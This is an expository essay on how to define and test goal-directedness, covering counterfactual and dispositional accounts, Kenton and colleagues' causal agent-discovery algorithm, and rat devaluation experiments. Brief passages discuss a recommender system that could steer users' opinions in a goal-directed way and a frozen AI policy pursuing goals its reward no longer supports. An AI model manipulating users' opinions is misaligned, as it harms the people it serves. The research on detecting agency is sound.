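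Manley and Wasserman claim that their proposal avoids five further problems, including one they call accidental closeness. Suppose, in the cat example, that the only mouse behind the wall tonight is exceptionally fast. On Lewis's account of counterfactuals, "if a mouse had come out, the cat would have caught it" is about the possible worlds closest to ours. In those worlds the fast mouse comes out and escapes, so the conditional is false. But whether the cat is hunting shouldn't depend on which mouse lives nearby. Their proposal considers the proportion of cases in which the cat would catch a mouse, so one fast mouse makes little difference.

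"Suitable" is hard to define, though. Someone who buys a lottery ticket with a one in ten million chance of winning is trying to win, but a threshold low enough to include her would also include the cat that is afraid of mice. We could instead compare her chance with what it would have been if she hadn't bought a ticket, which is zero. But dozing on a warm floor by a mousehole also improves a cat's chance of catching a mouse, so under this definition the dozing cat would be hunting.

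The proportion also depends on how we count cases. If we counted each size of salmon fillet separately, most of the cases could involve salmon. We need to weight the cases, perhaps by how often they occur in ordinary houses. *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?* (Vetter 2011) argues that the conditionals must be maximally specific, contrary to what Manley and Wasserman imply. But a description that left nothing out would already include whether the cat caught the mouse, so the conditional would add nothing.

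### Tugby's realism

Tugby thinks the long series of repairs and counterexamples gives us reason to try reversing the order of explanation, though he doesn't claim to have shown that every counterfactual definition must fail. On this view, goal-directedness is a real property of the cat, and it explains why the cat would chase a mouse. In *Teleology* he compares the question of whether the counterfactuals determine the goals, or the other way round, to the dilemma in Plato's *Euthyphro*.

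Tugby builds his view on Kroll's account, in which having a disposition means being in a state directed at an end. Such a state can start a process that would reach the end if nothing interrupted it. Tugby suggests that goals are the ends of complex systems whose dispositions are plastic and persistent. A system can therefore have a goal it never reaches. A cat can be set on catching a mouse that never comes, just as a lump of salt can be soluble without ever getting wet. Interruptions such as salmon and glass stop the process from finishing, but they don't change what it was directed at.

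Woodfield's empty clause was a problem because it was part of a definition, which had to be informative. Kroll's similar-sounding "without interruption" avoids this problem because he treats directedness as basic and derives the conditional from it. However, this leaves directedness itself without further explanation. McKitrick, in *Indirect Directness*, argues that Kroll's account doesn't adequately explain how dispositions are directed at things unless he clarifies several issues. According to *Teleology*, Manley and Wasserman complain that this basic directedness is no easier to understand than dispositions are.

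Another puzzle is how a state can be directed at something that never happens. Tugby answers that the state is directed at a type of event, such as catching a mouse, and that types exist as abstract entities even if nothing of that type ever occurs. Readers who don't accept such entities will need another answer.

Impossible goals are a problem for both dispositional and counterfactual accounts of goal-directedness. Ehring gives the example of Smith, whose goal is to accelerate a spaceship beyond the speed of light. Tugby thinks there may be a type for Smith to aim at even though physics rules it out, but he finds it hard to see how there could be logically impossible types. If there are none, someone trying to square the circle with ruler and compass has a goal that no disposition could explain. The counterfactual definition fails here too, because on Lewis's account any counterfactual that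 starts from an impossibility is trivially true. "If there had been such a construction, she would have found it" is therefore true of everyone, whether or not they have the goal.

A reductionist can also reject the choice that Tugby offers. The cat's eyes, brain and muscles, together with the laws of nature, could make the counterfactuals true, just as the structure of glass makes it true that it would break if struck. No separate goal would then be needed to explain them. Tugby replies that a property of a whole system can depend on its parts without reducing to them, and can explain things that a description of electrons would not. That is a reason to keep talking about goals in biology, but it doesn't show that a cat's goal is anything more than its mechanism and what that mechanism would do.

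### Using the conditional as a test

We can leave much of this unresolved if we only want to know whether a cat is hunting. Lewis calls the simple analysis false but keeps it as a "rough and ready generalization", since most fragile things would break if struck. *Teleology* likewise accepts that we can test for plasticity and persistence by putting a system in different situations, and that the results are evidence about its goal. A realist and a reductionist could therefore run the same experiments and agree about whether the cat is hunting.

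An electrician's tester is useful even though it would give a misleading result on a wire fitted with an electro-fink, a device that makes a dead wire live when the tester touches it. An electrician who suspects there is one can look for it and disconnect it. Similarly, we could test whether a cat wants a mouse by releasing a clockwork mouse from the hole on several evenings. If the cat turned to some salmon instead, we would repeat the test without the salmon. If glass stopped the cat, its scratching would still be evidence that it wanted the mouse.

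Deciding to repeat the test without salmon requires some idea of the cat's goal. Relying on such an idea would make a definition circular, but it is normal when weighing evidence. A doctor ignores a high temperature reading from a patient who has just drunk hot tea, even though the definition of fever doesn't mention tea.

Some useful tests don't require the cat to catch anything. We could tell the hunting cat from the dozing one by turning off the heating. The dozing cat would probably move somewhere warmer, and the hunting cat would stay. We could also turn the heating back on and fill in the mousehole in view of both cats. The hunting cat might then wait at another hole, but the dozing one would have no reason to move.

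## Testing whether behaviour follows its consequences

Romeo gets past a wall by following the rule "straight if clear, round if blocked". A clockwork Romeo with this rule built in would get past the same wall, but it would go on walking round walls even if that started taking it away from Juliet. The real Romeo would presumably try something else. To tell the two apart, we have to change the result of going round a wall and see whether the rule changes.

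Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects. They start from Dennett's idea that reasons move agents to act. A firm that sets a price because it expects that price to make the most profit is an agent, since it would probably set a different one if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would be no bigger if the pipe were wider.

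### A mouse on the ice

The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. It can go left or right to look for cheese. The floor is icy, so with probability p = 0.75 the mouse ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left.

If the mouse goes right, it can find the cheese in two ways. Either it keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right, or it slips and the cheese is on the left:

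chance of cheese when going right = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

If it goes left, the chance is 0.225 + 0.075 = 0.30. A mouse that wants cheese should therefore go right. The table shows which way it should go when we change the ice or the cheese.

| Change | p | q | Chance going right | Chance going left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
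| Cheese now usually on the left | 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| Mouse now usually slips to the opposite side | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| Both of these changes | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| Ice only a little worse | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.42 | Right |

If the mouse starts going left after learning that we have moved the cheese, its policy depends on what its choices lead to. The last two rows show how an experimenter could miss this. The chance of getting the cheese when going right minus the chance when going left is (2p − 1) × (2q − 1), so the better choice changes only if exactly one of p and q crosses a half. An experimenter who made the ice only a little worse would see the mouse keep going right, and might wrongly conclude that it ignored consequences.

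Kenton and colleagues distinguish two kinds of variable. Object-level variables describe what happens on a single run, and mechanism variables determine how it happens.

| Object-level variable | Its mechanism |
|---|---|
| Which way the mouse chooses to go | The mouse's policy |
| Where the mouse ends up | How slippery the ice is (p) |
| Whether the mouse gets the cheese | Where the cheese tends to be (q) |

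The distinction is clearest if we put the same mouse on the ice many times. When we change a mechanism, we change it on every run, so the mouse can learn about the change and choose its policy accordingly. When we change an object-level variable, for instance by lifting the mouse into the left-hand square, we do so on one run after it has settled into a habit, so it can't have prepared. Only the first kind of change can therefore show whether a policy adapts. Game theorists who work with causal models call these pre-policy and post-policy interventions, because the first comes before the agent chooses its policy and the second comes after.

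A mechanised causal graph shows both object-level variables and their mechanisms. For the mouse, arrows run from choice to position and from position to cheese, and each mechanism has an arrow to its own object-level variable. Two more arrows run to the mouse's policy from other mechanisms, the ice and the cheese's usual place. Many methods in causal machine learning assume that there are no arrows between mechanisms. The physical law that links altitude to air temperature, for example, stays the same however mountainous a country is. The mouse's policy, however, depends on other mechanisms, and Kenton and colleagues use that dependence to detect agents.

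### Cutting the links

The mouse adapts both to the ice and to where the cheese is, but it presumably cares about its position only because position affects whether it gets cheese. To test this, an experimenter could give the mouse cheese on half of all runs, whichever square it ends up in. Going left or right would then make no difference to its chance of getting cheese, so a mouse that only wants cheese would have no reason to respond to changes in the ice and would stop adapting to them. A mouse that liked the right-hand square for its own sake, perhaps because it was warm, would still switch to going left if the ice usually carried it to the opposite side.

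We can also cut the link between the mouse's choice and its position by carrying it to a square picked by a coin toss. Its choice then has no effect on whether it gets cheese. If we now move the cheese, a mouse that had been changing its choice to get the cheese will stop doing so. If the mouse still changes its choice, something other than the consequences must explain it, perhaps that the smell makes it turn towards the cheese.

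| Experiment | Mouse that wants cheese | Mouse that wants the right-hand square |
|---|---|---|
| Make the mouse usually slip to the opposite side | Switches to left | Switches to left |
| The same, with cheese given out regardless of position | No change | Switches to left |
| Move the cheese to the left | Switches to left | No change |
| The same, with the mouse carried to a random square | No change | No change |

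An arrow from one mechanism to another is terminal if it passes two checks. It must remain when we stop the variable at its start from affecting anything further on, and it must disappear when we stop the variable at its end from affecting anything. For the mouse that wants cheese, the arrow from the cheese to the policy is terminal. It passes the first check automatically because getting the cheese affects nothing else in the model. The arrow from the ice to the policy fails the first check.

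### From experiments to agents

An algorithm can find these arrows, given the results of enough experiments. *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes the principle behind it, which is to change one variable while holding all the others fixed and see whether a second responds. The algorithm does this for every pair of variables, in both directions, and then cuts links to find which arrows are terminal.

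The number of experiments grows quickly with the number of variables. The mouse's graph has six variables, which make 30 ordered pairs. Even if each variable had only two settings, there would be 16 ways to hold the other four fixed for each pair, so the algorithm might need 480 comparisons to draw the arrows. With twenty variables, it might need about 100 million. Kenton, answering a question online, thought the running time would grow with the square of the number of variables. The number of pairs does grow that way, but each pair may have to be tested under many different settings of the other variables. Faster methods exist, but they usually need extra assumptions.

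A second algorithm turns the arrows into a diagram of agents. It labels a variable a decision if a terminal arrow leads into its mechanism, and a utility (something an agent values for its own sake) if a terminal arrow leads out of its mechanism. It assigns decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows to the same agent. In the mouse example, it labels the mouse's choice a decision, the cheese a utility and the mouse's position neither. A third algorithm starts with a proposed diagram of agents and works out which arrows experiments should reveal.

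Kenton and colleagues prove that the first two algorithms recover the correct diagram under five assumptions:

1. Each agent has at least one decision and one utility, its decisions affect its own utilities, and no chain of such effects joins it to another agent.
2. After every change the experimenter makes, each agent adopts the best policy available to it, given what the other agents do.
3. An agent with several equally good policies always picks the same one, so it never switches without a reason.
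4. Only decisions have terminal arrows leading into their mechanisms.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way she likes.

The second assumption excludes most animals. Thorndike's chickens, for example, kept taking a roundabout path after he had opened a shortcut, which an ideal agent would not do, so the theorem guarantees nothing about them. The fourth assumption excludes anything that adapts as a decision does but isn't one. The theorem therefore shows only that these experiments can tell ideal agents from ordinary mechanisms in a system that contains nothing else.

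Kenton and colleagues make a weaker claim that assumes less. The procedure will find a decision if the model includes something the decision-maker cares about enough, and if the experimenter can make changes that alter the best policy and that the agent can respond to. Under these conditions, the procedure may also label non-decisions as decisions.

Some ordinary situations break the first assumption. If a robot helps a person and both want exactly the same thing, the algorithm assigns all of their decisions to a single agent. Or suppose a shopkeeper pays a boy to sweep her floor. Her policy of paying him makes the floor cleaner, but the payment on a given day affects his income and comes too late to affect the floor. In a case with this structure, the algorithm treats her payment as a chance event instead of a decision.

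Even so, the extra arrows can correct mistakes. Everitt and colleagues proposed in 2021 that a system recommending online content should aim for the clicks predicted by a model of the user rather than real clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. A diagram without mechanisms seemed to confirm this. But engineers often build such user models from past clicks. If people's opinions started to respond differently to recommendations, the click data would change, then the model's predictions, and then the system's policy. Kenton and colleagues conclude that such a system could be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way. A click predictor that never changed would break this chain, but the original diagram couldn't distinguish a fixed predictor from one that changed with the click data.

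### The rock and the marble

The rock in the pipe fails the test because its size wouldn't change if the pipe's did. Kenton and colleagues contrast this result with a definition that Orseau and others proposed in 2018, which counts a system as an agent if naming an objective lets us describe its behaviour more briefly. That definition depends only on what a system actually does, so it could count a well-fitting rock as an agent. It may also fail to count the mouse as one, because naming an objective can hardly shorten the description "goes right".

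The marble in a bowl fails the test as well. Suppose we release it on the right-hand side, so that it rolls left and comes to rest at the bottom. Then we drill a hole in the bottom, so that rolling left now leads to the floor. The marble still rolls left, however many times we repeat the experiment, because its direction depends on the slope underneath it, and the hole doesn't change the slope on the right-hand side.

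Tilting the bowl changes both the slope under the marble and the place it will end up, so rolling towards the new lowest point isn't enough for the marble to pass. We can separate the two changes by catching the marble after its first centimetre and always putting it down in the same spot, so that its direction no longer affects where it ends up. If we then tilt the bowl, the marble still sets off in a new direction, whereas the mouse that wanted cheese stopped adapting when we carried it to a random square.

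So this test excludes the marble without Bedau's appeal to value or Nagel's counting of independent variables. Unfortunately, it also excludes the kidneys. Suppose that working harder made them add water to the blood instead of removing it. Watery blood would make them work harder, which would make the blood more watery still. The kidneys would adapt no better than the magnetic pendulum would if we flipped its magnet so that it repelled the bob.

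### Whether the system can find out

A mouse that doesn't know the cheese has moved will keep looking in the old place, however much it wants the cheese. Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, include awareness of the change in their definition, so a system counts as goal-directed if it would adapt were it aware that its decisions had different effects. Awareness here requires only that information about the change can reach whatever sets the system's policy, and need not involve consciousness.

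People are easy to test because we can tell them that the consequences of their actions have changed. A mouse has to learn this from experience. Suppose it changes sides only after three failures in a row. Once we have moved the cheese, each trip to the right fails with probability 0.7, so the chance that the mouse's next three trips all fail is 0.7³, or about 34%. An experimenter who stopped after three runs would usually see no adaptation, just as one who stopped after four trials would have called many of the digger wasps rigid. Kenton and colleagues suggest watching many runs after the learning has finished, and note that complete precision would require infinitely many.

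When there are several agents, some may know about a change while others don't. According to *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024), earlier work assumed that either every agent could see an intervention before choosing a policy or none could. The paper extends the theory to cases where each agent knows about only some of the interventions. If we moved the cheese in view of one mouse but not another, we would expect only the first mouse to change its policy straight away. The second might adapt later, because it found the cheese missing or because the first mouse was now reaching the cheese before it did.

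The paper also uses causal games to represent commitment, where an agent gains an advantage by fixing its policy before the game begins. A shopkeeper does something like this when she announces that she will pay only for a clean floor. The boy can respond to her policy only if he knows it, so a test in which he didn't know it would miss the effect.

### The thermostat and its designer

Suppose someone alters a heater so that it cools the room instead of warming it. A thermostat set to 20 degrees switches the heater on when the room is at 17. The room falls to 16, and the thermostat leaves the heater on. Its thermometer registers every drop, but the thermostat has no way of changing its rule.

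If the designers had known about the altered heater, though, they would probably have built a thermostat that switched it on when the room was too warm. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, but not the thermostat alone.

The same test applies to artificial agents. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to take actions that earn it a reward. Engineers may then freeze the learned policy so that it no longer changes. A frozen policy that learned to go right for cheese will keep going right after we move the cheese to the left, although the same training with the cheese on the left would have produced a policy that goes left. By this test, the training process counts as an agent, but the frozen policy generally doesn't.

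The words "in general" matter here because a system can change what it does while its internal settings stay fixed. Miehling and colleagues point out that large language models adjust their responses to the history of a conversation without changing their parameters. Suppose such a model is steering a simulated car, and it compensates when we tell it that left and right have been swapped. Whether it has adapted under the definition depends on what we call its policy. The complete rule from everything it has read to everything it does hasn't changed, but the way it steers for the rest of the drive has.

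Kenton and colleagues regard the need to consider how a system came about as an important insight, though they admit it may seem inconvenient. They argue that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. Ryan Carey asked in a comment on their post whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. Tom Everitt, a co-author, answered that the reflex would have been different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution. He would say the same of an ant that fights for its queen. He suggested the term "proper agents" for systems that, like people, can adapt by themselves without having to evolve again.

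By that answer, the kidneys also pass the test after all, if they are considered together with their evolution. If working harder had always made kidneys add water to the blood, animals whose kidneys slowed down when their blood was watery would have survived better. A pendulum that formed by accident has no such history of selection.

Roman Leventov, in a critique of Kenton and colleagues, objects that a thermostat plus the history of its manufacture is an odd thing to call an agent, because most readers think of agents as physical systems. This might only be a problem of wording, which we could avoid by saying that the designers adapted and the thermostat inherited the result.

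Two identical objects can also get different verdicts, which is harder to accept. Suppose a plumber cuts a rock to the right size to block a pipe, and an identical rock rolls into the next pipe by accident. The plumber would have cut a bigger rock for a wider pipe, so the first rock passes the test when the process that made it is included, while the second fails. Yet both rocks behave the same way now and would respond the same way to any later change. Including the creation process therefore means giving up the idea that goal-directedness depends only on a system's present organisation.

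A creator's goal may also differ from the goal of what they create. Rosenblueth and Wiener's weapon homed in on innocent people, although its makers meant it to hit something else. If its steering had worked in reverse, the makers would have rewired it to suit their planned target. The weapon and its makers together adapt to hit the planned target, but the weapon by itself turns towards the innocent people. Anyone in its path would need to know what the weapon does by itself. The same could be true of a frozen AI policy whose behaviour in new situations no longer serves the reward that shaped it.

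The causal test's insight and its defect both come from using "goal-directed" for two properties, reaching an outcome across a range of circumstances and adapting to the effects of one's actions. A thermostat with a normal heater keeps a room at 20 degrees by switching the heater on in cold weather and off in warm weather. Under the plain counterfactual definition, it is goal-directed over that range of weather. It isn't adaptive, because it would follow the same rule if the heater cooled the room. The causal test is a good way to find where adaptation takes place, whether in an animal, a designer, a training process or a species, but a system that fails it may still be very good at reaching its outcome in the circumstances it was made for.

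The answer also depends on how long we give the system to adapt. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues contrast a person who puts on a coat when cold with a species that may grow warmer fur over many generations. An afternoon's experiment would reveal only the first adaptation. They suggest extending the framework to represent changes on different timescales, which would let us say that a reflex is fixed over a lifetime but adapts over evolutionary time.

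### Choosing the variables

The test also depends on which variables we put into the model. Kenton and colleagues give an example involving a thermometer's blueprint, the thermometer built from it, and whether that thermometer reads correctly. Three people model this situation, and two of them leave part of it out.

| Variables in the model | Labelled a decision | Labelled a utility |
|---|---|---|
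| Blueprint, thermometer, correct reading | Blueprint | Correct reading |
| Thermometer, correct reading | Thermometer | Correct reading |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

These results are consistent with one another. In the full model, the thermometer's mechanism is the way builders turn a blueprint into a thermometer. In the model without the blueprint, the mechanism is whatever determines which kind of thermometer gets built, including the designer's choice. All three models correctly show that someone produced the thermometer on purpose, but they place the decision or the goal at different points in the chain.

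*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* goes further, arguing that nobody can say whether a system has agency without first choosing a frame. A frame consists of four commitments: where the system ends and its surroundings begin, which causal variables to use, what makes a goal meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. The physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person with a stick illustrates the first, since the stick is part of the person for some purposes and part of the surroundings for others. Abel and his co-authors cite Kenton and colleagues on the choice of variables, and claim that one plausible choice can reveal an agent where another reveals none. They acknowledge that their argument is purely philosophical, with no formal definition of a frame and no proof.

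MacDermott and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who waters his lawn with a sprinkler to keep the grass green. He would water less if someone replaced the grass with a type that needed less water. If the sprinkler broke, he could still walk round his garden, but he would have no agency in a model that contained only the sprinkler and the grass.

The choice of frame seems less arbitrary than Abel and his co-authors claim, because it can depend on the question being asked. There is good reason to leave out a thermostat's designers when asking how it will cope with a faulty heater, and to include them when asking why thermostats suit the heaters they come with. Once a person has chosen a frame, they don't get to decide the result, such as whether the mouse starts going left.

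It would be more worrying if two people asking the same question about the same system could get opposite answers. Kenton expects that changing a model's level of detail usually won't change whether it contains an agent, although he has no results to prove it. It can change the number of agents. In a common design for reinforcement learning, a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an actor picks the action with the best prediction. If we change what the actions lead to, the critic's predictions change. The actor adapts only through the critic, since it would keep the same policy if we held the critic's predictions fixed. A detailed model of this design contains two agents with different utilities, while a coarser one contains a single agent pursuing the reward. Leventov prefers to model it as a single agent, with the critic as part of the actor's mechanism.

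If a model treats the critic as the only agent and the actor as a mere mechanism, the system appears to have no incentive to influence the reward, because the critic is optimised only for accurate predictions. Kenton and colleagues consider that conclusion wrong, and their algorithms avoid it by identifying the actor as an agent too.

MacDermott gives a more damaging example, a decision problem with the same causal structure as the mouse's. The algorithm finds an agent when the problem is drawn with mechanism variables but not when it is drawn without them, although the two versions are essentially the same model. He objects that the theory doesn't define what makes a variable a mechanism. Even specialists have classified variables differently. In 2021, Langlois and Everitt treated an agent's policy as an ordinary variable rather than a mechanism, which Kenton and colleagues say led to some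 confusion.

Carey raised the same problem about physical systems, whose variables don't come already sorted into mechanisms and object-level variables. Everitt replied that we can sort them when a situation repeats. For example, a gambler might play the same slot machines over and over, picking a machine and getting a payout each round. The first payout depends on the machines' odds, and the gambler's policy in the second round depends on that payout. If we leave the first round's events out of the model, we get an arrow from the odds to the gambler's policy. The odds and the policy are mechanisms because they govern every round, while the picks and payouts are object-level variables because they happen anew in each round.

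This works for a mouse that we put on the ice a thousand times. Leventov points out that it works less well for people, because a person can change policy after a single event. Someone who slips once on an icy path may buy better boots that afternoon, and anyone dealing with that person has to allow for the change. The division into runs was meant to rule out a one-off event changing a mechanism, so the sorting is least reliable for the systems that adapt most easily.

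Leventov also objects that a mechanism we can't change, and can observe only through its effects, may be just the modeller's invention. Everitt replies that the experiment doesn't have to be practical. He thinks its main value is that someone could carry it out in principle, which clarifies what a claim about agency means. That is a reasonable defence of the definition, but under it an algorithm for discovering agents from data loses some of its appeal.

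The algorithm draws an arrow if a response differs at all between two conditions, but with real data the experimenter has to decide how large a difference to count. A mouse that goes right on 96 runs out of 100 before a change and on 93 afterwards may have adapted slightly or not at all. Once the arrow is drawn, the label doesn't depend on how well the mouse adapts. A mouse that copes with any change to the ice or the cheese within three runs is an agent, and so is one that takes ten thousand runs and responds only when the cheese moves. MacDermott and colleagues propose recording how quickly, how well and to how many different changes a system adapts, which would distinguish the two mice.

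## Telling which outcome is the goal

The experiments on the ice could distinguish a mouse that wanted cheese from one that wanted the right-hand square. But a mouse that gets the cheese also smells it, fills its stomach and leaves crumbs on the floor, and the same results would fit a mouse whose goal was any one of these.

Scheffler called the problem of telling which outcome is the goal the difficulty of multiple goals. In his example, a cat crouching at an empty mousehole would also go after a bowl of cream if one came within range. Adding the bowl to what the cat is already doing gives "a cream-attaining causal chain", as Tugby quotes him. Braithwaite's variancy is the set of circumstances in which a system reaches an outcome. This set has many members for both the mouse and the cream, so by Braithwaite's definition the cat's behaviour is plastic towards both. But nobody would say that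 the cat is crouching at the hole to get cream.

Other candidates are harder to tell apart because they all occur when the cat catches a mouse. Some are side effects, such as the mouse squeaking or the house having one mouse fewer. Others are steps toward the catch, such as getting within pouncing distance. Still others are broader descriptions of the same catch, such as catching a small animal or getting food.

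### Circumstances that separate the candidates

To tell which of two outcomes is the goal, we need a circumstance in which the same behaviour can't lead to both. Romeo's climb takes him to Juliet, to the far side of the wall and out of the street. The table shows what he would do if only one of these were his goal.

| Circumstance | Wants Juliet | Wants the far side | Wants to leave the street |
|---|---|---|---|
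| Juliet is behind the wall | Climbs | Climbs | Climbs |
| Juliet comes out into the street | Stays with her | Climbs | Climbs |
| Juliet is behind the wall, and a nearby house has its door open | Climbs | Climbs | Goes into the house |

We could watch Romeo climb to Juliet every night for a year and learn nothing about which outcome he wanted. If she came out one night and he stayed with her, that one evening would rule out both of the other candidate goals.

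To test whether the cat is crouching at the mouse hole to get cream, we have to change what the crouching could lead to. Putting a bowl of cream in front of the cat would show that it likes cream, but not why it was crouching there. The cat would probably leave if it saw us fill in the hole, but stay if it saw us pour away all the cream in the house. That would mean the crouching depends on the chance of getting a mouse, not cream.

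Not every dependence of this kind reveals a goal. The cat would also leave if the floor flooded, but it isn't crouching there to keep the floor dry. To reveal the goal, the change has to affect what the behaviour brings about and, as far as possible, nothing else.

We can separate a side effect from the goal by providing one without the other. A cat that was after the squeak would lose interest in mice that couldn't squeak, and might go to a loudspeaker that played the sound. The cat does try to get close to the mouse, but only as a step toward catching it. It would stop trying if getting close no longer led to a catch, and it wouldn't bother if the mouse ran into its paws. Kenton and colleagues' terminal arrows mark the outcomes that a system would still pursue if they led to nothing further.

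### Spoiling the reward

Animal psychologists have used this method since the early 1980s to find out whether a rat presses a lever in order to get food or out of habit, because the sight of the lever triggers the pressing.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and also gave them a second food that didn't depend on pressing. They then gave one group an aversion to the food it had worked for, and a control group an aversion to the free food. When the rats were allowed to press the lever again, but received no food, the first group pressed less than the control group. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

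This procedure is called outcome devaluation. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005), the food was sucrose pellets, and an injection of lithium chloride made the rats ill after they ate the pellets.

The lever gave no food in the final test, so the rats couldn't learn by trial and error that pressing it now led to something unpleasant. They had to combine two things they had learned separately, that the lever produced these pellets and that the pellets were now unpleasant. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the same two requirements. The animal must know that its action produces the outcome, and must be able to judge the outcome by its current needs. In this field, an action counts as goal-directed if it responds to devaluation and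 as a habit if it doesn't.

The result shows that the rat's goal is the pellet rather than pressing the lever, but not whether it wants this pellet in particular or food in general. A rat that wanted any kind of food would also lose interest in a lever that produced something it couldn't stomach. Other experimenters devalue a food by letting the animal eat its fill. Iguchi and colleagues (*Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, 2017) fed rats for an hour on either ordinary lab chow or the food they had worked for, then gave them the lever for three minutes. A rat that only wanted to fill its stomach should press about equally after two equally filling meals. After eight days of training, the rats pressed less when they had filled up on the food the lever produced than when they had filled up on chow.

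A rat may also fail to respond to an outcome's loss of value because it hasn't found out about it. Balleine and colleagues taught 16 thirsty rats to pull a chain and then press a lever, or the reverse. The rats trained with water, then had one session with sugar solution. The researchers made eight of them ill straight afterwards and the other eight ill six hours later, a delay that had left the sugar's value unchanged in earlier experiments. The next day, with no sugar available, the first eight performed the second action less often than the others, but the first action just as often.

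The rats still seem to have been doing the first action for the sugar. When the experimenters made sugar available again, the rats that had become ill straight away soon cut back on both actions. In a second experiment, rats that had tasted the sugar again after their illness did less of the first action even in a test without sugar. Balleine and colleagues argue that the illness directly affects the action closest to the reward, while the earlier action depends on the sugar's value as the rat has experienced it.

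### Giving the reward away

Another test of what an animal is after, called contingency degradation, keeps the reward as attractive as before but makes the action unnecessary. *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* describes a version in which rats pressed one lever for grain pellets and another for chocolate pellets, in separate sessions. The first press in any second had a 1 in 20 chance of producing a pellet. Each second without a press had the same chance of producing a free pellet, which was always of the same kind, say grain.

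| Chance each second of that lever's own pellet | With a press | Without a press | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grain lever | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Chocolate lever | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |

In a 20-minute session with the grain lever, a rat could expect about 60 grain pellets whether it pressed all the time or never. A rat that pressed to get grain would therefore have no reason to press. The chocolate lever shows whether the free food has just made the rat less hungry, since a less hungry rat should press both levers less. *Controlling one's world* reports the same kind of comparison with marmosets, which worked for juice at a touchscreen.

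In *Striatal Acetylcholine Dip-Rebound Is Induced by Direct-Pathway Neurons and Encode Action-Outcome Contingency*, mice learned to press a lever for food, then began getting it at random times instead, about every 80 seconds. After eight days they pressed significantly less than on the first day, but they evidently still wanted the food, because they visited the food tray just as often. However, a habit might also fade over eight days if food stopped following each press, so this is weaker evidence of a goal than a change in the first few minutes of a devaluation test.

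### When pressing becomes a habit

After long training, rats often keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want. *Dopamine role in learning and action inference* replots results from an experiment that compared rats that had earned 120 rewards in training with rats that had earned 360. The amount of training affected how much devaluing the food reduced pressing at the start of the test. The usual explanation is that practice strengthens a direct link from the lever to the movement, until whether the animal currently wants the food no longer affects its pressing.

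A rat with such a habit may still have a goal. If we blocked its way and it went round the barrier to press the lever, pressing the lever would be its goal under the counterfactual definition. The devaluation test shows only that its pressing no longer depends on wanting the food.

Behavior doesn't always shift from goal-directed to habitual as training increases. Iguchi and colleagues tested separate groups of 10 or 11 rats after 2, 8 and 16 days of training. Only the 8-day group was sensitive to devaluation, so the rats with the least training looked as habitual as those with the most. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* reports that rats working for alcohol pressed less after drinking their fill, even after at least 100 training sessions.

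Part of the difference may come from how the rats earned their rewards. Iguchi and colleagues made food available at random intervals averaging 60 seconds, so a rat that pressed ten times a minute would earn almost as much as one that pressed sixty times. The rats in the alcohol study needed about three presses per reward, so sixty presses earned six times as much as ten. De Wit and colleagues note that animals trained on interval schedules like Iguchi's are less sensitive to devaluation.

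Habits have been harder to produce in people. At the time of de Wit and colleagues' paper, only one experiment had shown that longer training made people less sensitive to devaluation. In that 2009 study, Tricomi and colleagues trained 16 people for one day and 15 for three days to press keys for two snacks. De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce the effect, including two close replications of the 2009 study.

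| Outcome and how it lost its value | People | Training compared |
|---|---|---|
| Electric shock, avoided with a pedal; experimenters disconnected one wrist | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal |
| Unpleasant noise, avoided with a pedal; experimenters removed one earpiece | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| Coins worth points; some now cost points | 43 | 32 and 160 trials per signal, in the same people |
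| M&Ms and corn chips; people ate one until they wanted no more | 64 | 1 day or 3 days |
| M&Ms and popcorn; people ate one until they wanted no more | 51 | 1 day or 3 days |

None of the five experiments showed that longer training produced habits. In the shock experiment, people cut their responses by an average of 74% for the disconnected wrist and 2% for the other. In the experiment with corn chips, the three-day group averaged 8,642 key presses in training and the one-day group 1,897. After eating one of the snacks, the one-day group made 0.24 fewer presses per second for it and 0.42 more for the other. The three-day group made 0.40 fewer and 0.44 more, so it was no less sensitive to having eaten the snack.

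These failures are informative because De Wit and colleagues calculated that 16 people would give them an 80% chance of detecting an effect as big as the original appeared to be, and the samples were much larger than that. But the evidence against an effect was only moderate in the coin and corn-chip experiments, and weak in the shock experiment. In the noise experiment, the evidence very slightly favoured a difference between the groups, although the people with the most training didn't differ significantly from those with the least. People do reach for a light switch during a power cut, so the more likely explanation is that a few days in a laboratory, with clear instructions, don't bring such habits out.

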